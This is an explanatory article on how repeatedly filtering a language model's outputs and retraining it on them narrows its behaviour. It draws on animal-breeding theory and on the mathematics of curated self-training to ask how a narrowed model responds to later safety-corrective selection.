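# How Repeated Self-Filtering and Self-Distillation Narrow a Model's Behavior, and What That Does to Later Safety Correction

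## How a model is filtered and retrained on its own outputs

Self-training means training a language model on text that the model, or an earlier version of it, has written. Developers usually sample many outputs, filter out those that fail a test or score poorly, and train on the rest. They can then repeat the procedure with the new model. If this works, each round raises the average of whatever the filter scores. Repetition also tends to narrow the range of things the model does. Animal and plant breeders face a similar trade-off. Choosing the best animals as parents improves the herd but reduces the inherited variation on which further improvement depends. Breeding theory describes how fast this variation declines and how its loss affects later selection, and part of that theory carries over to models.

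### Outputs as draws from a distribution

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the output ends. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, so for each prompt *x* the model defines a distribution *p*(*y* | *x*) over all outputs *y*. Variation is how widely the answers differ on a given trait, such as length, correctness or whether they contain a warning, when the same prompt is sent many times.

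Two sampler settings affect this spread. A low temperature increases the differences between token probabilities, and a high one reduces them. Top-p truncation cuts off the tail by limiting each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*.

### One round

In a made-up example, a prompt asks how to get from a station to a museum, and the model has five possible answers. A, B and C recommend the tram in different words. D recommends walking and warns of a dangerous crossing, and E recommends a bus. A has probability 0.6, and the other four have 0.1 each. One round then runs as follows.

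1. **Sample.** The developers draw 900 outputs and get, on average, 540 copies of A and 90 of each other answer.
2. **Filter.** A scorer rates clarity from 0 to 10. A gets 5, B and C get 8, and D and E get 2. The developers keep the top third: all 180 copies of B and C, and 120 copies of A picked at random to fill the quota.
3. **Train.** They adjust the model's weights to make the 300 kept outputs more probable. A learner that copies the kept frequencies exactly now gives A probability 0.4, B and C 0.3 each, and D and E zero.
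4. **Replace.** The new model supplies the samples for the next round.

Experiments differ in what the loop's last step passes to the next round. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) keeps training the previous round's model, so both its weights and its text carry changes forward. *Break Step* (2026) has the model continue 4,200 prompts and uses a quality filter to keep 2,100 of the continuations. It then trains a fresh copy of the original model on those, so only the text carries changes forward.

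### Kinds of filter

The most common filter is a pass/fail test. Developers sample several solutions to each problem and fine-tune the model on the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling fine-tuning. The test removes failures but doesn't change the proportions among passing answers, so if one correct method appears six times as often as another before filtering, it still does afterwards. Once every output passes, the test removes nothing. Before then, it changes the mix of problems, because a problem with no correct samples contributes nothing to training.

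Best-of-*n* ranking draws *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. When *n* is 8, the kept answer comes from the highest-scoring tenth of the model's answers 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Ranking keeps only the top answer even when all *n* are good, so it continues to select as long as scores differ, even if the differences are only noise in the scorer. Developers often use best-of-*n* just to choose a reply for a user, but it becomes part of a self-training loop when they train the model on the selected answers.

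Filtering can work without an outside scorer. Some loops keep the answer that most samples agree on. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee, 2026) prompts a model to check its own candidate solutions and trains it on those it accepts, without an answer key.

Self-distillation can also work without a filter, with the next model training on whatever the previous one produced. Here, the term covers any training of a model on the outputs or output probabilities of itself or its predecessor. Current papers often use it more narrowly. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), for example, the teacher and student are the same model, and the teacher typically sees extra information in its prompt.

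Loops of this kind are common in research. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes them as a cycle of generation, reward and optimization and lists 48 methods that fit. In 18 of these, the score is used only to decide what goes into the training data. The others use it in the training objective, for instance as a reward for reinforcement learning. Because the survey lists published methods, it is limited evidence about industrial use. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) call rejection sampling fine-tuning widely used and cite reports from several developers, including the teams behind Kimi and GLM. Neither source establishes how many rounds a typical commercial model goes through.

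### Measuring variation

"Narrower" can mean several things, and each has its own measure.

- **Entropy** is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible answers. A model with an entropy of 2 bits is as unpredictable as one that picks evenly among four answers.
- **The chance that two samples differ** is 1 − Σ *p*², one minus the sum of squared frequencies. Common answers dominate it, because squaring makes small probabilities negligible.
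- **Variance of a trait score** is the average squared distance of the score from its mean. It depends on the trait, so a model can be uniform in tone and varied in length.
- **Semantic diversity** ignores wording. One can sort answers by meaning and apply either of the first two formulas to the groups, or measure distances between numerical representations of the texts.
- **Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct. For a prompt on which the model succeeds with probability *c*, it equals 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ, and researchers average it over many prompts.

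In the museum example these do not all move the same way.

| Measure | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 5 | 3 |
| Entropy | 1.77 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Chance that two samples differ in wording | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Chance that two samples differ in meaning | 0.34 | 0 |
| Variance of the clarity score | 3.60 | 2.16 |

Two samples are now more likely to differ in wording because A no longer dominates, but every answer recommends the tram. Someone who tracked only the third row would conclude that the model's behavior had broadened.

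The same split occurs in real models. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own unfiltered output for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the starting model, but its collision entropy, −log₂ Σ *p*², was 0.91 bits higher because the most common words took up a smaller share of the text. These figures describe word frequencies, not whole answers, and they depend on the sampler. All the entropy measures fell at a training temperature of 0.70 and rose at 1.25. *No Model Required* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with repeated fine-tuning, syntactic variety declined faster than variety in vocabulary or meaning.

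On a single prompt, pass@1 and pass@k move in the same direction because both rise with *c*, but when they are averaged across prompts, one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, and after a round it solves them 90% and 0% of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while average pass@10 drops from 0.83 to 0.50. Gurung and colleagues report a milder case with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They drew four solutions per problem and trained the model on the correct ones. On the Cobalt problem set, pass@1 rose from 0.5% to 0.7% and pass@64 fell slightly, from 21.9% to 19.8%. On OJBench, another problem set, pass@64 rose from 2.9% to 3.5%.

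### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with a short formula:

response = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the whole population)

Heritability, as this formula uses it, is the share of a trait's total variance that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes, which parents reliably pass on. Suppose a herd averages 8,000 kg of milk per cow a year, the chosen parents average 9,000 kg (with bulls rated by their female relatives), and heritability is 0.3. The next generation should then average 8,300 kg. The other 700 kg of the parents' advantage came from good feed, luck and gene combinations that reproduction breaks up.

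Dividing the parents' advantage by the standard deviation of the trait gives the selection intensity, and the formula becomes

response = heritability × selection intensity × standard deviation.

A breeder who selects just as strictly in a more uniform herd therefore gains less. The same is true in the museum example. All outputs together average 5.0 for clarity and the kept outputs average 6.8, a gap of 1.8 points, or 0.95 standard deviations. A model that copied the kept outputs perfectly would gain the full 1.8 points. After the round, the standard deviation has fallen from 1.90 to 1.47, so equally strict selection would now produce a gap of only 1.4 points. If variation keeps shrinking, a trait can reach a selection limit, where it stops responding to continued selection.

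| In a herd | In a retraining loop |
|---|---|
| One generation of animals | The outputs sampled in one round |
| An animal's measured trait | An output's score |
| The chosen parents | The kept outputs |
| Heritability | The share of the gap that the next model reproduces |
| Response | The change in average score from one model to the next |
| Mutation and outside stock | Sampling noise, outside data, text from an older model |

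The heritability row is the loosest analogy. A retrained model's average score can fall below that of the kept outputs because training stopped early, or because a noisy scorer kept outputs that only looked good. It can also rise above that of the kept outputs if training makes the most common kept answer even more common and that answer scores well. The "share" then exceeds one, which is impossible for a true heritability.

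A model also has no individuals, mating or chromosomes. All its outputs come from one set of weights, and training on answers to one prompt changes the answers to others, which has no parallel in a herd. Two kept answers do not produce offspring that inherit half from each, so nothing corresponds exactly to the reshuffling of genes in reproduction. A gene variant that no parent carries is gone until mutation or new stock restores it, whereas an untruncated language model gives every output some probability, so in practice answer D would become very rare instead of impossible. But if only a few hundred samples are filtered, D may be too rare to appear among them, which would have the same effect as losing it.

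### Why the range shrinks

Three separate causes narrow a model in such a loop, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The filter's selection criterion is the obvious cause of the narrowing. Discarding low-scoring outputs reduces the variance of the scores and also removes whatever else those outputs contained. The clarity filter did not score answers on whether they included warnings, but it removed the only answer with a warning because that answer was unclear.

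The learner can also sharpen the distribution it copies, but Sumit and colleagues show that it does not have to. When a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average gradient is Σ *p* ∇log *p* = ∇Σ *p*, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Their standard loop departs from that ideal by training on each sampled answer twice and by sampling with top-p truncation. They ran it on Qwen3-1.7B with 3,000 trivia questions and no filter. In four rounds the entropy per token of the generated answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), although accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed. The loop kept 79.5% of its entropy per round. Switching off truncation raised that to 85.6%, and training once on each answer raised it to 94.4%. With both changes entropy stayed flat, but they ran that version only once.

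The remaining cause is finite sampling. An answer with probability 0.001 has a 41% chance of not appearing among 900 outputs, and a model cannot learn from an answer that is absent. Breeders call such accidental loss drift. Drift can narrow a model even when the loop does not push its weights in any direction on average. The random changes cancel out on average but still lower entropy on average, because a step toward evenness adds less entropy than an equal step away from it removes. Consistent with this, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that under repeated self-distillation, entropy moves up or down at random in a single step and falls in expectation over the long run. Sumit and colleagues' flat curve covers only four rounds, too few to rule out such a slow decline.

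### The question of later correction

Suppose that after several rounds the museum's developers decide that answers should mention the dangerous crossing, so they replace the clarity filter with one that selects for warnings. This is corrective selection, in which a later filter selects for a safety-relevant behavior that earlier filters did not select for or selected against. How much will the new filter change the narrowed model, compared with how much it would have changed the model before any filtering?

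A model that has been repeatedly filtered and retrained on its own outputs might respond weakly to a new safety filter, because the earlier rounds have removed the variation that the new filter would select from. It might instead respond strongly, because much of that variation is hidden rather than destroyed. In selectively bred herds, for example, part of the loss of variation is temporary, which is known as the Bulmer effect. Filtering would also leave the model's behavior concentrated in a few patterns that a new filter can shift together.

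## What breeding theory says about variation under selection

Selection reduces inherited variation in two ways. It leaves the chosen parents with genes that offset one another, which lowers the variance within a generation or two but does no lasting damage. It also makes some gene variants rarer, and in a small herd chance can then eliminate some of them, which is a slower but lasting loss. A herd can still respond well to a new breeding goal if it lost variation mostly through offsetting genes, but not if it lost the variants themselves.

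### Genes that offset one another

In an organism that carries one copy of each gene, a trait might depend on two genes, each with one version that adds a point to the trait and one that adds nothing. If both versions are equally common and the genes vary independently, a quarter of the population scores 0, half scores 1 and a quarter scores 2, so the variance is 0.50. If a breeder then discards everything that scores 0, the survivors are an even mix of three types (those with the favorable version at the first gene only, at the second only, or at both), and the variance falls to 0.22.

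The frequency of the favorable version of each gene has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. That change alone would have lowered the variance only to 0.44. The rest of the drop comes from a new association between the genes, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Any survivor without the favorable version of one gene must have the favorable version of the other, so the totals vary less.

If the genes lie on different chromosomes, random mating halves the association in each generation, because every offspring inherits the two genes independently. The variance rises to 0.33, then 0.39, and approaches 0.44. The average stays at 1.33, so the population keeps its gain while recovering most of the lost variance. The remaining 0.06 of the loss came from the change in gene frequencies and does not return.

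When a trait depends on thousands of genes of tiny effect, no single gene has much influence on which animals become parents. Selection therefore barely changes each gene's frequency, and the permanent loss of variation is nearly zero. The temporary loss remains because it comes from associations between pairs of genes. Each association is tiny, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of genes, so together they add up. Michael Bulmer, a biomathematician at Oxford, derived this result in 1971 using the infinitesimal model, which simplifies the problem by assuming an effectively infinite number of genes. *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability* (Bulmer, 1974) extended it to genes on the same chromosome.

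### Bulmer's recursion

Suppose a breeder keeps every animal above a cut-off, a scheme called truncation selection. Let *x* be the cut-off and *i* the selection intensity, both in standard deviations above the average. For a normally distributed trait, the variance among the kept animals is lower than in the whole population by a fraction

*k* = *i*(*i* − *x*).

For the top 20%, *x* is 0.84, *i* is 1.40 and *k* is 0.78. The genetic variance among the parents falls by a smaller fraction, *k* times the heritability, because the breeder selects on the trait, not directly on the genes.

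Half of the genetic variance among offspring comes from differences between their parents. The other half comes from chance in which genes each parent passes on, so it appears even among full siblings. As Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, points out, selection of the parents leaves this second half untouched. If *d* is the deficit, meaning the original genetic variance minus the current one, then

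next *d* = *d*/2 + *k* × heritability × current genetic variance / 2.

Each generation, recombination halves the existing deficit and selection adds to it. If the genetic and environmental variances both start at 1, the initial heritability is 0.5. After one generation the deficit is 0.78 × 0.5 × 1/2, or 0.195. After the next it is 0.238, the sum of 0.098 (half of the old deficit) and 0.140 (the new contribution). In the table, the breeder selects the top 20% in generations 0 to 9 and picks parents at random from generation 10 on.

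| Generation | Genetic variance | Heritability | Gain in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 10 (random parents) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0 |

Most of the loss in variance happens in the first generation. The variance then levels off when selection removes as much each generation as recombination restores. The Bulmer effect lowers the gain per generation by about 20%, and the gain then holds at that level, so a breeding program keeps making progress.

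Stricter selection makes little difference. When Dekkers works through the same case with only the top 5% as parents, genetic variance falls from 100 to 73. After selection stops, it recovers to 87, 93, 97, 98 and 99, while the average stays where it was. Because *k* can never exceed 1, genetic variance under the recursion can't fall below about 71% of its starting value when heritability starts at 0.5, or below 50% even when heritability is 1.

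These floors assume that reproduction reshuffles genes freely. Each generation breaks up a fraction *r* of the association between two genes, where *r* is 1/2 for genes on different chromosomes and smaller for genes close together on the same one. Bulmer showed that the size of the deficit depends on the harmonic mean of *r* over all pairs of genes, which gives tightly linked pairs more weight. In fruit flies, which have three large pairs of chromosomes and no crossing-over in males, he put this mean at 0.1 or less. With a mean of 0.1, his formula gives a settled genetic variance of 0.45 instead of 0.75 in the example above. Recovery is also slower, since a pair of genes with *r* = 0.01 takes 69 generations to lose half of its association.

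Real traits depend on a finite number of genes, so both kinds of loss occur together. Bulmer suggested that the formula still holds approximately if we replace the "original" variance with the variance that would return if selection stopped. Breeders can therefore tell the two losses apart by stopping selection for a few generations and seeing how much variance returns.

The temporary loss can slow the permanent one. Negm and Veller (2026), in *The effect of long-range linkage disequilibrium on allele-frequency dynamics under stabilizing selection*, studied selection for intermediate values of a trait. This kind of selection builds up associations between variants quickly and removes rare variants slowly. A variant that raises the trait tends to occur alongside others that lower it, which masks its effect and weakens selection against it. In simulations with 1,000 genes, formulas that included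 this masking predicted the frequencies of rare variants better than formulas without it.

### Robertson's theory of limits

Selection would eventually fix every favorable variant in an infinitely large herd, meaning all other versions of the gene would disappear. In a finite herd, chance eliminates some favorable variants before selection can make them common. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated how often this happens.

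His measure of herd size is the effective population size *N*, the size of an idealized population that would lose variation by chance at the observed rate. It is often well below the headcount, for example when a few bulls sire most of the calves. Let a variant start at frequency *q*, and let *s* be the difference in relative breeding success between animals with two copies and animals with none. If each copy adds the same amount, the chance that the variant becomes fixed is

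(1 − e^(−2*Nsq*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

Under truncation selection, *s* equals the intensity *i* times the trait difference, in standard deviations, between animals with two copies of a variant and animals with none. For a given set of genes, the expected limit therefore depends only on the product *Ni*. If a breeder selects the top 20%, a variant with a frequency of 10% and a difference of 0.1 standard deviations has a 43% chance of fixation when *N* is 20 and a 94% chance when *N* is 100. In the smaller herd, more than half of such variants are lost even though the breeder is selecting for them.

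When *Ns* is small for every gene, the total gain is 2*N* times the first generation's gain. This is because chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*) of the genetic variance each generation, so each generation's gain is smaller than the last by the same fraction. The herd reaches half its total gain in about 1.4*N* generations, or sooner if selection on individual genes is strong. For rare recessive variants, which affect the trait only in two copies, this can take about 2*N* generations. The textbook chapter *Long-term Response* describes 2*N* times the first gain as an upper bound, but Robertson's own algebra allows up to 4*N* times for rare variants under strong selection, and potentially much more for rare recessives.

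The theory implies a tradeoff between short-term and long-term gains. A breeder who measures a fixed number of animals can raise *i* only by keeping fewer parents, which lowers *N*. Robertson showed that *Ni* is greatest when the breeder keeps half of the measured animals. The next table assumes 100 measured animals per generation, an effective population size equal to the number of parents, and many genes of tiny effect. Gains are in units of heritability times the trait's standard deviation.

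| Share kept | First generation's gain | Eventual gain | Generations to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 80 | 70 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 56 | 28 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 21 | 7 |

Keeping 20% of the herd overtakes keeping 5% after about a dozen generations, but keeping 50% takes roughly a hundred generations to overtake keeping 20%. The share that is best in the long run is therefore a poor choice for a short program. Robertson also noted that the exact share can matter very little, because a large herd gets close to the highest possible limit over a wide range of shares.

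A brief drop in herd size can do lasting harm, mostly by eliminating rare variants. A single breeding pair carries four copies of each gene, so a variant with a frequency of 5% has only an 18.5% chance of being among them. Robertson calculated that the possible further gain from such variants drops to 14% of what it was. Two more generations with a single pair only halve it again, because any variant that survives the first drop has a frequency of at least 25%. He concluded that breeders need more animals to preserve an unselected strain than a highly selected one, because useful variants are more likely to be rare in the unselected strain.

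Robertson acknowledged that he kept each gene's effect constant relative to the trait's standard deviation and ignored linkage. He also noted that strict selection can itself lower *N*, because the best animals often come from the same families. Hospital and Chevalet, in *Interactions of selection, linkage and drift in the dynamics of polygenic characters*, report that linkage and chance losses together can produce results far from those of the infinitesimal model. Robertson thought his theory would be more useful for designing and interpreting experiments than for exact prediction. Even so, it has held up fairly well. *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, from an evolution textbook, compares it with a range of experiments, whose gains after 50 generations lie just below the predicted curve.

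### Mutation turns a limit into a slow response

Robertson's limit applies to the variants present at the start. Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, calculated what happens when new ones keep arising. If mutations raise and lower the trait equally often, the gain per generation eventually settles at

2*N* × *i* × (variance added by mutation per generation) / (standard deviation of the trait).

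Hill used data almost entirely from bristle counts in fruit flies to estimate that mutation adds variance equal to about one thousandth of the environmental variance. The review *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* gives a similar figure for many traits and species. In the worked example, with an environmental variance of 1 and an effective population size of 20, mutation would sustain a genetic variance of only 0.04. Selecting the top 20% would then produce a gain of 0.055 per generation, about one eighteenth of the original gain. With an effective population size of 500, the sustained variance would be 1 and the original gain could continue indefinitely, if we ignore the Bulmer effect and assume that useful mutations never run out.

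The response from new mutations builds up slowly because every mutation starts as a single copy. Hill expected new mutations to matter little for about 20 generations, but perhaps to matter substantially after that. According to the evolution textbook, they make little difference even over 50 generations. Hill's formula for mutations of small effect is consistent with the textbook. With an effective population size of 25 and mutation adding 0.1% of the initial genetic variance each generation, new mutations raise the 50-generation gain by only about 3%. They contribute a larger share of the gain later, as the original variation runs out.

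Keightley and Hill (1987), in *Directional Selection and Variation in Finite Populations*, analyzed selection, mutation and linkage together. They found that if mutations are unlinked and symmetric in their effects, the total variance that mutation adds matters much more than whether it comes from a few large changes or many small ones.

### Why a trait stops responding

A plateau does not by itself show that variation has run out. Hill notes that the trait may still be improving too slowly for the experimenter to notice. If improvement has stopped, at least four explanations are possible.

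**Exhausted variance.** The herd has fixed or lost all the variants that affected the trait. If chance largely determined which variants were lost, lines bred separately from the same stock will have lost different ones, and Robertson showed that crossing those lines allows further progress.

Natural selection opposes the breeder's selection when the animals with the best scores leave fewer offspring. Hill cites mice bred for small size, whose fertility changes along with their weight. He also describes gene variants that strongly raise the trait in animals with one copy but kill those with two. The breeder keeps choosing carriers, but such a variant can never become fixed.

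**Physiological constraints** can limit a trait. A fly cannot have fewer than zero bristles, and a hen lays at most about one egg a day. At these limits, genetic differences may remain but no longer show in the trait.

**Non-additive variance.** The animals still differ genetically, but parents do not pass their advantage on. Suppose an animal scores 1 if it has two different versions of a gene and 0 if it has two identical ones. When both versions are equally common, half the animals score 1. If a breeder mates only those animals, half their offspring also score 1. Heritability is therefore zero, even though the trait varies as much as a yes-or-no trait can.

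Relaxing or reversing selection helps to distinguish between these explanations:

| Cause of the plateau | When selection stops | When selection reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted variance | The average stays put | No response until new variants arise |
| Opposing natural selection | The average slips back | A quick response |
| Physiological constraint | The average may stay put | A response if hidden variation remains |
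| Non-additive variance | The average stays put | Little response at first |

These patterns are expected, and several causes can act at once. Breeders have run such reversals on herds and laboratory lines that had stopped improving.

### What could take the place of recombination in a model

The Bulmer deficit disappears only because reproduction breaks up the combinations that selection favored. A filter can create similar combinations in text. If it keeps the answers with the highest sum of clarity and friendliness, many of them will be very clear but curt, or very friendly but vague, so clarity will tend to go with curtness. The total score will then vary less than before, even if clarity and friendliness each vary almost as much. For this variation to return, the next model would have to vary the two qualities independently.

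Standard training works against that. Because a language model predicts each token from those before it, it learns which features occur together. A model that copied the kept answers exactly would preserve every association among them, as if *r* were zero for every pair of genes. The loop would then resemble the breeding of clones, where such a deficit persists. Raising the sampling temperature or adding outside text could widen the range again, but these resemble mutation and new stock rather than recombination. The closest counterpart to recombination is imperfect copying, in which the model learns clarity and friendliness as separate features and produces combinations that were rare or absent in its training data. Whether retrained models do this, and how strongly, would have to be tested.

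Developers could test whether a model recovers lost variation by relaxing selection, as breeders do. After several filtered rounds, they would switch off the filter and keep retraining the model on its own samples, with no outside data and no change in temperature. If the variance of the score recovers while its average holds steady, something in the loop is restoring variation, as recombination does in breeding. If both return to their original values, the model is more likely reverting to its earlier behavior. If the variance stays low, the loop cannot restore the lost variation on its own. The unfiltered runs by Sumit and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities, because no filter had narrowed their model beforehand.

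## The mathematics of repeated filtering

If developers can draw unlimited samples and the next model reproduces the kept outputs exactly, random sampling and learning errors have no effect, and only the filter can change the model. The amount of narrowing then depends on whether the threshold for keeping an output changes, whether scores have a maximum, and whether anything adds new variation between rounds.

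### A fixed test finishes in one round

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a model gives answer *y* to a prompt, and let *a* be the share of its answers that pass a test. After one round, each passing answer has probability *p*(*y*)/*a* and each failing answer has probability zero. Every answer the new model gives passes, so a second round with the same test divides by 1 and changes nothing. If the museum's developers kept every answer that scored at least 5 for clarity, answers A, B and C would have probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 after the first round and every later one.

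Models trained on their own correct solutions often improve for several rounds. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, attribute this to finite samples. A model that passes the test more often gets more training examples from the same number of questions, so it learns the passing answers more accurately and passes even more often. Leaving out some small corrections, their guaranteed success rate for the next round is 1 − *k*/√*v*, where *v* is the current success rate and *k* falls as the number of questions grows. With *k* = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% is guaranteed about 63% after one round and 75% after two, and the guarantee levels off at about 77%. Below a starting rate of about 4%, the guarantee falls with each round. These figures are lower bounds, so a real model could do much better.

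Ranking keeps working for longer because its cutoff rises as the outputs' scores rise. If the museum's developers select the top third a second time, only B and C remain, and selection stops only because B and C tie. In general, keeping the top fraction *q* in each of *t* rounds has the same effect as keeping the top *q*ᵗ of the original outputs once.

Filtering with a fixed test also changes the mix of problems in the training data, because easier problems supply more correct examples. This does not affect a perfect learner, which learns the answers to each prompt separately. In a real model, it can pull the answers to harder problems toward the style of the answers to easier ones.

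### Choosing among several outputs

Some image generators show a user four pictures and let the user enlarge a favorite. The enlarged pictures can end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when this cycle repeats.

In their model, a curator sees *K* outputs drawn independently from the current model and picks one. Each output *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), and the chance of picking it is proportional to its weight *w*(*x*) = e^(*r*(*x*)). An output with weight 3 therefore beats one with weight 1 three times out of four. The next model trains only on the picks, so

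next *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × average of [*K* *w*(*x*) / (*w*(*x*) + total weight of the other *K* − 1 outputs)].

The multiplier can't exceed *K*, so a single round changes little when the curator sees only a few outputs. When *K* is very large, the total weight on display is close to *K* times the model's average weight *W*, and the rule simplifies to

next *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *w*(*x*) / *W*.

Each round multiplies the probability of *x* by e^(*r*(*x*)) and renormalizes. After *t* rounds, the probability of *x* is proportional to *p*₀(*x*) e^(*t r*(*x*)), where *p*₀ is the starting model.

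The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train a model on human preferences. RLHF usually maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the new model's outputs, which is zero only when the two models are identical. The distribution proportional to *p*₀(*x*) e^(*r*(*x*)/β) maximizes the objective, because the objective equals a constant minus β times the new model's KL divergence from that distribution. Curating for *t* rounds therefore gives the same model as RLHF with a penalty of β = 1/*t*. Ten rounds of filtering with a mild preference are equivalent to one optimization with a penalty of 0.1, even if the developers never write down a reward and only apply the same filter each time.

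The gain in each round depends on how much the weights vary. If the *K* outputs on display have weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the expected weight of the pick is Σ*w*²/Σ*w*. This exceeds their plain average by

Σ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)² / (*K* Σ*w*),

where the first sum runs over all pairs. On average, each squared difference is twice the variance. The total weight Σ*w* can't exceed *K* times the largest possible weight, *w*max. Averaging over many displays then gives

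gain in average *w* ≥ ((*K* − 1)/*K*) × variance of *w* / *w*max.

(The published proof has ≤ at this step, but the argument requires ≥.) For very large *K*, the gain is exactly the variance divided by *W*. As in the breeder's equation, a population with no variation does not improve. The result is about *w*, but when rewards differ only slightly, the average of *r* also rises each round by about the variance of *r*.

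This inequality also shows that the variance must shrink to zero. Average weight can't rise above *w*max, so its total gain over all rounds is finite, and so is the sum of the variances. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the starting model gives the best-scoring outputs a positive probability, the loop converges to a model that produces only those outputs. The outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other, because the multiplier depends only on reward. In the museum example, B and C would end up with half the probability each, and any difference between them that the curator ignores would remain.

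"Best" here means the best of all outputs the starting model could produce, including ones nobody has seen. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and has twice the weight of every other answer. With very large *K*, its odds double each round, so its probability reaches about one half after 30 rounds. But a loop that draws a few thousand outputs per round would almost certainly never sample it, and would converge to something worse.

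The researchers illustrated the theory with a model of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each round, they drew 50,000 images from the model and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model's output collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class. Although this reward didn't specify a class, the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

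### Mixing in reference data

Now suppose a share α of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference, such as real data or outputs saved from the starting model. The next model then gives every output at least α times its reference probability, so the filter can make a low-reward output rarer but can't eliminate it.

Ferbach and colleagues show that average weight still rises above its starting value. They also bound how far the model moves when the curated share, 1 − α, is below 1/*K*. If curators choose among four outputs and a sixth of the data is curated, no output becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as in the reference. In their confidence experiment, when two thirds of the training data were real images, the ten classes stayed roughly equally common while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

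Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that under the same condition the loop settles on a single distribution, whatever model it starts from. Each round multiplies the guaranteed maximum distance from it by *K*(1 − α). They leave open whether the loop always converges for smaller reference shares when *K* is finite. For very large *K*, they give the end point explicitly:

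*p*(*x*) = α × reference probability of *x* / (1 − (1 − α) *w*(*x*)/*W*),

where *W* is the average weight at the end point. Suppose the reference contains a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, with weights 3 and 1. With no reference data the good answer takes over completely. It settles at 73% when α is 0.2, at 37% when α is 0.5 and at 15% when α is 0.8. Developers who mix in reference data to preserve variation therefore give up some of the gain.

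Reference data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the reward. Without it, two equally common answers with the same reward stay at half each, but raising one reward by 0.01 eventually eliminates the other answer. With enough reference data, a small change in reward shifts the outcome only slightly.

### Three filters on a bell-shaped trait

Ferbach's theorem assumes a highest possible reward, but some traits have no practical ceiling. Suppose a trait's values start out on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and higher values are better. Three versions of the loop gain the same amount in the first round but behave differently after that.

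**Smooth reweighting** multiplies the probability of each value *x* by e^(*sx*), as in the curation model with very large *K* and *r*(*x*) = *sx*. The exponent of the bell curve changes from −*x*²/2 to −*x*²/2 + *sx*, which equals −(*x* − *s*)²/2 plus a constant. The curve moves up by *s* and keeps the same variance, so the next round moves it up by *s* again.

**Exact truncation** keeps the top 20% of outputs in each round and copies them perfectly. After five rounds, only the top 0.2⁵ of the original outputs remain, or 0.032%. Their scores all lie above 3.41 and average 3.67.

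**Truncation with refitting** also keeps the top 20%, but the learner can only represent bell curves, so it fits one with the same average and standard deviation as the kept outputs. Each round multiplies the standard deviation by 0.468, so the gains in the average form a geometric series that adds up to 1.40/(1 − 0.468), or 2.63.

The table gives the average after each round, with the standard deviation in parentheses. The smooth filter uses *s* = 1.40.

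| Round | Smooth reweighting | Exact top 20% | Top 20%, then refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 (1.00) | 1.40 (0.47) | 1.40 (0.47) |
| 2 | 2.80 (1.00) | 2.15 (0.36) | 2.05 (0.22) |
| 3 | 4.20 (1.00) | 2.74 (0.30) | 2.36 (0.10) |
| 4 | 5.60 (1.00) | 3.23 (0.27) | 2.50 (0.05) |
| 5 | 7.00 (1.00) | 3.67 (0.25) | 2.57 (0.02) |
| Eventually | No limit | No limit, but ever smaller gains | 2.63 (0) |

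The results in the first column depend heavily on unlimited samples. By round five, half the outputs lie above 7, but only about one in 800 billion of the starting model's outputs would. No real loop could produce such outputs by filtering alone, so the steady gains and constant variance would not last.

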